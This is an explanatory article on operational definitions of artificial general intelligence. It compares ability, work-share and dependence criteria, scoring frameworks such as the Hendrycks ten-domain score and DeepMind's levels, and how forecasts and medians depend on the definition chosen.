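# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence and the forecasts based on them

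## What an operational definition of AGI has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. Several AI companies say they aim to build AGI, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and in 2026 some users of the newest systems began to argue that it had already arrived. The term does not specify a test, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. An operational definition provides a test by stating what to observe, and how, to decide whether a system is AGI.

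### How the term has been used

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper on future weapons, gives an early definition of AGI. It defines AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They need not be conscious. The term spread later, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007.

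In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the proposal, under which AI programs pass when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample of jobs came from an American employment listing and included computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson answered colleagues who might find this far too hard by pointing out that humans do all of those jobs.

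Today's work-based criteria are mostly adjusted versions of the employment test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, but conceded that probably no single person could pass them all. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, excludes physical jobs such as roofing and dishwashing. Its working definition covers the vast majority of non-physical work, done at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

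The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", leaving out autonomy and economically valuable work. By 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the company's new statement of principles had shifted the emphasis from AGI and its long-term risks towards AI as a tool already changing society.

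A different approach defines advanced AI by its effect on the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) calls AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition by transforming the economy through scientific research alone, even if it remained poor at most other jobs. The drawback is that nobody can apply the definition until the transition is well under way. The size of the effect is also hard to judge. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) observes that AI could have transformative effects that still fall far short of an industrial revolution, and proposes separate levels of transformation to distinguish these cases.

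### Why the familiar wordings cannot be scored

Scoring a real system against the OpenAI charter would require deciding what its terms mean. "Most" work might mean most occupations, hours or wages. "Humans" might mean average workers or the specialists employers hire. "Outperform" leaves open whether a system qualifies if its work is better but costs ten times as much. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) calls these unspecified choices hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

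One commitment in OpenAI's charter depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Two honest forecasters could put the same project's chance at 80% and 20% simply because one took the definition to cover office work and the other took it to cover all paid work.

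Survey designers had the same problem. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term AGI because it was already associated with particular groups and opinions. They instead asked experts about a "high-level machine intelligence" that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have.

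An operational definition closes these gaps by fixing five things:

- an observable, meaning the performance, the work or the output that someone will examine;
- a threshold, meaning how much of it is enough;
- a reference population, meaning the people with whom the system is compared;
- a date or base year for the tasks that count;
- a judge, whether a person, a committee or a mechanical rule.

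An operational definition of AGI needs a base year, which people leave out more often than any other part. If the test covers "the jobs people do" and the list follows the labour market, every job that machines take over drops off the list, and the machines' share may never reach the threshold. Nilsson described a version of this problem when he noted that many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. The remedy is to use a base-year basket, the set of tasks people were paid for in one fixed year, as the denominator from then on.

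### Three families of criteria

Most proposals belong to one of three families, according to what they observe.

An **ability criterion** is based on how well a system performs on tests, whether or not anyone uses it for work. Some criteria are batteries of tests, such as a 2025 proposal that scores AI in ten cognitive domains. Others use trial work. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of computer-based work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

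A **work-share criterion** measures the fraction of some body of human work that AI does or could do. Karnofsky included one in a more detailed account of transformative AI. Systems meet it if they can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of total wages worldwide.

A **dependence criterion** is based on what would be lost if AI, or the people, were removed. In Todd's example, AI research counts as automated if giving up the AI would slow progress more than firing all the human researchers involved.

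The table sets these three beside the two looser wordings.

| Wording | Observable | Threshold | Reference population | Date or base year | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Economically valuable work | "Most" | "Humans" | None | None |
| Müller and Bostrom | Professions a machine can carry out | "Most" | A typical human | None | None |
| *How to test for artificial general intelligence* | Multi-day tasks on a computer | As good as the human | A skilled human | Tasks set at the time of the test | The person who sets the tasks |
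| Karnofsky | Tasks behind jobs and wages | Majority of jobs, or over 50% of wages | Workers at similar cost | 2016 | Each reader's own judgement |
| Todd | Pace of AI progress after a removal | Greater loss without the AI | The researchers involved | None | None |

The more careful definitions also have weaknesses. The result of the Turing-AGI Test depends on which job the judge picks. Karnofsky described the detailed definition as "far from precise", and applying it requires estimating what AI could do across the whole world economy. The removal test requires comparing two situations that no company is likely to create on purpose.

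### Feasibility and adoption

AI may be able to do a job at an acceptable cost long before anyone uses it for that job. According to MIRI, Nilsson's employment test depends on whether we can automate the jobs, not whether anyone has. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues made the same distinction in their survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter notion than the earlier one of the same name, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The wording also excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, an example that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) quotes from a 2016 survey with the same definition.

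*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters widely used products and workflows, and later it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But the report points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

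It is easy to confuse feasibility with deployment. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe "full automation of labour" (FAOL), another milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues, as requiring economic deployment, but this term also refers to feasibility: it means that every occupation could be fully automated.

Adoption can be measured from payrolls, invoices and usage logs, but it also reflects law, habit and customers' tastes, so it may be a poor measure of what the technology can do. Feasibility is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it is hard to establish for a whole occupation until somebody has tried to automate it. Ability criteria are always about feasibility, while work-share criteria can be about either. Most removal tests presuppose adoption, at least within one company, since taking away a tool that nobody uses has no effect.

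### Attaching a date

A forecast of AGI applies only to the definition it uses. A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the probability that AGI under that definition will have arrived by each year. The median is the year in which that probability reaches 50%, which is not necessarily the most likely single year.

In the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues report, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the 2047 median leaves out the one-in-ten chance of arrival within four years of the survey. From the 2022 survey to this one, the median moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060, but the 10% date moved only two years earlier. The definition matters at least as much as the percentile, since the survey's median for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, 69 years later than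 for HLMI.

Some forecasts give a probability for only one date. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10% or more, which isn't enough to derive a median date. He thought a thorough investigation would fairly likely produce an estimate of 10% or more, and almost certainly one of 1% or more.

Other forecasts are conditional, and assume that the event will happen at some point. *Forecasting AI Progress* has a question of this kind about consequences, which surveys in 2016 and 2019 both asked: respondents were to assume that HLMI, as each survey defined it, will one day exist and then say how good or bad its effect on humanity would be. For dates the condition changes the arithmetic:

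probability by year *t* = probability that it ever happens × probability by year *t*, given that it happens

A forecaster might give AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The forecaster's conditional median is then 2047, but the unconditional probability of AGI by 2047 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The unconditional median is later, in the year by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no unconditional median but can still give a conditional one. Treating the two kinds of median as the same makes forecasters seem to disagree more, or less, than they do.

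### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

No single criterion suits every use. Officials who plan for unemployment or retraining can follow adoption, because wages and jobs respond to what employers do, and Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves more time to observe and adjust. Adoption is the wrong criterion for the risk that AI systems take control away from people. A dangerous system might exist inside one company before any customer has seen it, and it might not meet any definition of AGI. A criterion for that risk should give early warning, even if it sometimes gives false alarms.

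A contract needs a definition that produces a verdict both sides must accept. METR cites a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI financially, as $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check that figure, but it is a poor guide to ability, since a company could earn the money from narrow products or build an AGI and lose money on it. For people who plan AI research, a general threshold is less useful than milestones on the way, such as the automation of coding or of AI research itself. Todd recommends naming these milestones directly instead of using the term "AGI".

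Sarma and colleagues report that participants in policy exercises held in 2024 made dramatically different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

Aguilera Briones offers five criteria for judging a definition, together with an audit of who controls it. Combined with the distinctions above, they give a set of checks that a reader can apply to any proposal:

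1. What result would show that a system has *not* met the definition?
2. Which tasks count, and did someone fix the list before seeing the results?
3. Which people set the bar (the median adult, a well-educated adult, a specialist), and with what tools and how much time?
4. Must the system work on its own, or does output count if a person prompted and corrected it?
5. Is the question whether AI could do the work or whether it does, and at what cost?
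6. Will the rule mean the same in five years, and do revisions leave earlier results alone?
7. Who declares the verdict, what do they stand to gain from it, and who can appeal?
8. Could a system pass and still lack the thing that the purpose requires?

Chess is the standard warning for the last of these. MIRI recalls that in 1958 leading researchers thought building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect, and that as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a grandmaster-strength program to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess machines overtook the best human players in the 1990s, but they could do little besides play chess.

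Aguilera Briones rates the OpenAI charter "partial" on all five criteria. No second assessor has repeated the ratings, but the reasons for them are specific. The charter compares AI with human workers across a broad range of work. It does not specify a list of occupations, a standard of quality or cost, or a rule for updating the baseline as work changes.

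## Defining AGI by test scores and task lists

An ability criterion needs a list of abilities, a pass mark for each and a rule for combining the results. OpenAI's charter has none of these. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply them by using tests that psychologists give to people. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

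### How the score works

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now draw on. For over a century, researchers have given people many kinds of mental test and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which results rise and fall together. The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. The top layer is a single general factor, included because people who do well in one broad ability usually do well in the others.

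Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. They divided each domain's points among narrower skills and described tasks for each skill, often with a pass mark:

- Science is worth 2 points. A system earns 1 for the top grade in one subject (physics, chemistry or biology) on the American Advanced Placement exams, and 2 for the top grade in two.
- Induction is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns nothing below the human median, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th.
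- Avoiding hallucination, or made-up facts, is worth 4 points. The system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without searching the internet.
- Long-term memory storage is worth 10 points. Testing takes place in a new session with external tools switched off, often after 48 hours' worth of other experience. One task is to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story.

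The results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), were as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to changed rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
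| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination, some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

A third of the 30-point rise came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Reasoning added 7 points and mathematics 6.

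Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's web page. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, to score higher, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it act as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100%. GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because that model was released in August 2025. Anyone may produce a newer score, but a person has to assess the tasks, and two graders may reach different totals.

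### What the total can hide

Suppose system A earns full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, while system B earns 9 out of 10 in every domain. Both score 90%, but system A would start each session with no memory of the previous day's clients, projects or mistakes, so it couldn't do most jobs that last longer than a day. Reynolds (2025) makes this objection in *From Checklists to Clusters* and calls the framework a "flat checklist".

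Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point, using the same case of a 90% score with no memory, and recommend publishing the ten results alongside the total. They also warn that developers can use a strong ability to mask a weak one, for instance by feeding a model a huge amount of text each time in place of memory. They defend equal weights on the grounds that nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. Reasoning tests predict how people will do on other mental tests, but the same may not hold for machines.

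Another remedy is to change how the domains combine. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10]^(1/*p*)

Here each *s* is a domain score, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. For a system with nine domains at 100% and one at 10%, these means are 91%, 79% and 53%. Fourati's proposed score averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

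These numbers are less reliable than they look. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, but Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one thousandth would double the result, and the 24% depends partly on the same choice. The measure is also very sensitive to small gains from zero. Fourati simulates raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30%. On the published domain scores, that change raises the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean to 54%.

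### Khoja's forecast

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has made dated forecasts of the score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine where GPT-5 lost points and what kind of advance would recover them. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9% and a pass mark of 80%. On a test of intuitive physics, the best models barely beat chance, but Khoja and Hiscott think general progress could fix that too. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, roughly as big as the first reasoning models in 2024.

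Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring 95% or more by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. After newer models came out, Khoja reported being more confident in the forecast.

The 95% threshold removes much of the problem with averages. A system with no long-term memory storage cannot score above 90%, and a system at 95% must earn at least half the points in every domain. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give an 80% chance that some AI will earn at least 8 of the 10 points for memory storage by the end of 2028. If both forecasts hold, the chance of a 95% total by then, given success on memory, is at most 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. Khoja therefore allows a substantial chance that the "ordinary" gaps will cause the delay. Evidence that these gaps will close on time is thin, often just two models' results on one test.

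### DeepMind's levels

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems by level instead of by percentage. They consider how many kinds of cognitive task a system can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The top two levels below follow the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

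| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks but count learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at level 1, and in their 2025 revision they still marked level 2, Competent AGI, as "not yet achieved". They think level 2 matches most earlier definitions best, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4.

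The word "skilled" makes level 2 harder to reach than it sounds. Nobody is a median translator, accountant, programmer and lawyer all at once, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any one person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts level 2 as its working definition but describes it as "median human-level" and roughly as intelligent as a single human, which is a much lower bar.

Nobody can yet apply the levels mechanically, because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they say that clear-cut ratings will require a standard benchmark. DeepMind has started work on one, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a framework and a public contest to build the tests. According to Endigest, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, the framework covers ten abilities, including attention and social cognition, and compares AI with a demographically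 representative sample of people. If so, the reference population would again differ from the skilled adults used in 2023.

### Objections to the human yardstick

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human cognition is not general. In their view, evolution equipped people for a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people fail to notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. A definition that calls human breadth "general" is therefore inconsistent, they argue, and sets too narrow a goal for AI.

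Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

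The objection is stronger against the name than against the measurement. Someone who wants to know when AI will match an educated adult can use the Hendrycks score whether or not such adults are "general". Goldfeder and colleagues would aim instead for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can fill gaps in human skill. They would measure how fast it learns, but they would still need a list of what is important.

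A reader of Todd's essay raised the more practical difficulty that an expert can do far more with mathematical software than with pencil and paper. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with part of this by fixing the test conditions. For example, several of their fluency tasks last 60 seconds, and they allow no tools for arithmetic.

### Tests that wear out

A fixed test loses value once AI systems do well on it, even if they still lack the ability it is meant to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of tests to try to avoid this problem. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, so the tests consist of unfamiliar puzzles. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, Fourati reports scores of about 10% to 18% for GPT-5, depending on the configuration. By April 2026, IntuitionLabs listed 83.3% for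 GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The jump also weakens Fourati's argument that GPT-5's low ARC-AGI-2 result supports the stricter score of 24%. GPT-5.4 Pro would need to score above 80% on Fourati's scale for the two measures to keep agreeing, but no system with a zero in memory storage can score that high.

It is also unclear what the puzzles measure. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse. Some failures that look like poor reasoning may therefore come from trouble perceiving the puzzles. The third version replaces the puzzles with games, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as requiring agents to plan, adapt, and cope with novelty and ambiguity.

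Replacing old tests makes it harder to compare models over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) assembled results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Early models had no scores on newer tests, and developers had often stopped reporting older tests for recent models. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition specifies tasks, not datasets. Passing a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. Graders can rephrase questions to catch models trained on the answers, or switch to a better test when one appears. This keeps the definition usable for longer, but a 2028 score may be based on different tests than the 57% score from 2025. Khoja's forecast does not name a grader to settle such differences.

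### Task lists and trial work

Another way to avoid tuning is to keep the test secret. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argues that developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. In his Turing-AGI Test, the judge therefore does not reveal the multi-day work assignment in advance. The candidate, human or machine, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. Ng prefers testing work to testing conversation partly because imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the original Turing test.

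Passing the test once would show that a system can learn one job. To test generality, judges would have to repeat the test across many jobs, at several days each, and Ng does not say how many jobs would be enough.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose a public list with a pass mark. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that doing eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They divide the tasks into three groups:

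- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without inventions, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays, Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

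Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges decides, and a task counts if it is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has done it. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so at face value Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even. At one point, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

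Passing is harder than "eight out of ten" suggests. A system that does all six of the easier tasks still needs two of the hardest four, so even if it can translate the proofs, it must produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prizewinning quality. Most people who count as generally intelligent could do none of these. A system could also fail solely on literary taste, which the judges have broad discretion to assess.

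### Why a score is not a forecast of automation

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. It measures general cognitive abilities and leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how of particular trades. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that AI can do 57% of jobs. The score also gives hearing the same weight as mathematics, regardless of how much employers pay for each, and lacking a single ability can prevent an AI from doing a job that requires it, even if the AI has all the other abilities needed.

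Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. In early 2026, Todd said AI was still worse than almost anyone at some tasks, including managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

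## Defining AGI by the share of work AI can do or does

Many forecasters define AGI directly by work because test scores are a poor guide to automation. A typical work-share criterion is that AI can do 90% of cognitive work. This doesn't specify which work counts, whether to count tasks or jobs, which year's work to use, or how cheap the AI must be. The same AI system can be far above or far below the threshold depending on those choices.

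### Which work counts

The broadest criteria cover all paid work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), an economic model of life after AGI, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. This includes physical work, since computers could control the machines that do it.

Other criteria cover only cognitive work. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the research funder Open Philanthropy defines AGI as AI that can do roughly 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He counts any part of a job as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. Even plumbing includes cognitive tasks under this definition, because a plumber has to make sense of what they see. The term "knowledge work" usually means office and professional jobs, which excludes plumbing.

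The narrowest common criterion covers remote work, which a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. To estimate its share of all work, the research organisation Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote, and an analyst checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages.

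An AI system that could do all of this remote work and nothing else would meet any remote-work criterion, but it could do less than half of all American work, whether measured by tasks (34%), jobs (37%) or wages (46%). It would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if "economically valuable work" covers only work done on computers, but not if it covers all paid work.

### Tasks, jobs, hours and wages

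Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that the average remote job pays about 45% more than the average job that people must do in person. An AI system that could do every remote job would therefore be 4 percentage points short of half of all wages, and 13 points short of half of all jobs. AI that starts with well-paid office work will meet a wage threshold before it meets an equal threshold for jobs. A threshold based on hours is neutral to pay, because a surgeon's hour counts the same as a cleaner's.

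The gap between tasks and jobs can be much larger. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and AI can do 90% of all tasks. What share of jobs can it do from start to finish? The answer depends on where the missing tasks fall:

- If every job contains one task that AI cannot do, AI can do no whole job.
- If all the missing tasks belong to the same tenth of jobs, AI can do 90% of jobs.
- If the missing tasks fall at random, AI can do 0.9¹⁰ of jobs, or about 35%.

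Remote tasks cluster heavily in certain jobs. Epoch AI found that in about 13% of occupations, all five of the most important tasks were remote. If the 34% of tasks that are remote were spread at random, this would be true of only about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵). Still, 13% is far below 34%, so a forecaster who reads "a third of tasks" as "a third of jobs" will overestimate how many people AI could replace outright. The 37% figure for whole jobs does not justify this reading. Epoch AI suggests that the figure reflects the looser standards of the pandemic, when a video call could stand in for a visit to the doctor.

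The two shares can also diverge because jobs are hard to automate in part. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion to the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson points out that the tasks within a job depend on one another and that employers have organised them around one person who knows the whole context. Handing a fifth of them to a machine usually means reorganising the work, which has typically taken decades. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them within a few years, many employers may never reorganise for partial automation. The share of tasks AI could do would then rise for years with little effect on jobs.

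### The farming problem

More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what those workers did. But farming is only about 1% to 2% of the American economy, according to Epoch AI, so farm machines do only a small share of today's economically valuable work. The share of work that machines do therefore depends on whether the total is the work people did before mechanization or the work that is economically valuable today.

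Commentators disagree about which work counts as the total in OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work". One view is that AI would have to perform more than half of economically valuable work even after the economy has adjusted to it. Payments for AI would then exceed half of GDP, and wages would fall well below half. This reading avoids the absurd result that farm machines count as AGI.

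The opposing view is that we should measure value at today's prices, before AI changes them. Someone in 1800 who could telephone the present and ask what share of the economy depends on mechanised farming would hear a tiny number. They would hear a tiny number for top hats too, and conclude that neither will matter much. The same mistake could happen with AI. If AI did all remote work almost for free while human manual work remained valuable, its share of the economy at the new prices might be small.

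Defenders of the adjusted measure reply that people in that world would not feel that AGI had arrived, because AI still could not do most of what people then did for a living. They add that ordinary software might gradually automate half of today's tasks over fifty years, which would look like normal economic growth rather than the arrival of AGI.

History supports the second reply. Davidson estimates that we may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If the base year were 1700, an 80% threshold might therefore have been met without any AI. New occupations cause the same problem over shorter periods. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

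A base-year basket, which fixes the tasks in advance, is still the better choice for a dated forecast. Its denominator does not shrink when AI gets cheaper, and applying it does not require predicting the future economy. Using a recent base year and a high threshold answers most of the objection about gradual automation. Davidson's report weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. The companion article uses 2022 in one place, but a two-year gap makes little difference compared with a gap of fifty years.

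### A worked case

Suppose an economy has 100 paid hours of work, 60 of task A and 40 of task B, all at a wage of $1 an hour. AI then takes over A at 5% of its old cost. People want no more of A than before, and all 100 human hours move to B at the old wage. AI now does A for $3, and people do B for $100. We can measure AI's share in three ways:

- **Base-year basket.** AI does 60 of the original 100 hours of work, which is 60%.
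- **Human-equivalent hours.** This counts AI's output as the hours people would have needed to produce it. AI's share is 60 ÷ (60 + 100) = 37.5%.
- **Current spending.** AI receives $3 out of $103, or about 3%.

Only the base-year measure puts AI above a 50% threshold. The spending measure also falls as the technology improves, when it should rise. If AI's cost falls from 5% to 1% of the old cost, AI's share of spending falls from 3% to 0.6%.

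AI's share of human-equivalent hours can change even when its abilities do not. The share depends partly on what happens to displaced workers. If the 60 hours of human labour that AI replaced stay idle, AI's share is 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%. If those people find work in B, it is 37.5%. A country could therefore fall below the threshold by helping people find new jobs. The share also depends on demand. If cheap AI led people to buy ten times as much of A, AI would account for 86% of human-equivalent hours but 23% of spending.

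### The task-continuum model

The worked example is a simple version of a model economists use to study automation. In this model, all the tasks in the economy lie along a line from 0 to 1. Machines do the tasks up to some point on the line, and people do the rest. As AI improves, the point moves to the right. Output depends on how much of each task gets done and how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

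Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily tasks can replace one another. It is 0 if they cannot do so at all. When a task becomes cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1, as happened in farming, and rises if σ is above 1. Epoch AI's example of a rising share is textiles in the Industrial Revolution, when powered looms made cloth cheaper and the industry's share of the British economy grew.

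In the simplest version, where all tasks start at the same cost and σ is the same for every pair, AI's share of spending is:

*a* × *p*^(1 − σ) ÷ [*a* × *p*^(1 − σ) + (1 − *a*)]

Here *a* is AI's share of the base-year basket and *p* is AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. Replacing the exponent 1 − σ with −σ gives AI's share of human-equivalent hours. The table uses the values from the worked case, *a* = 60% and *p* = 5%.

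| Elasticity (σ) | Base-year basket | Human-equivalent hours | Current spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 87% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 97% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 99.8% | 97% |

When σ is 1, AI's share of spending equals its share of tasks, and the two sides of the farming debate would reach the same conclusion. They disagree more the further σ is from 1. AI's share of spending was lower in the worked case (3%) than in the top row (7%) because the worked case assumed that people would want no more of A as they grew richer.

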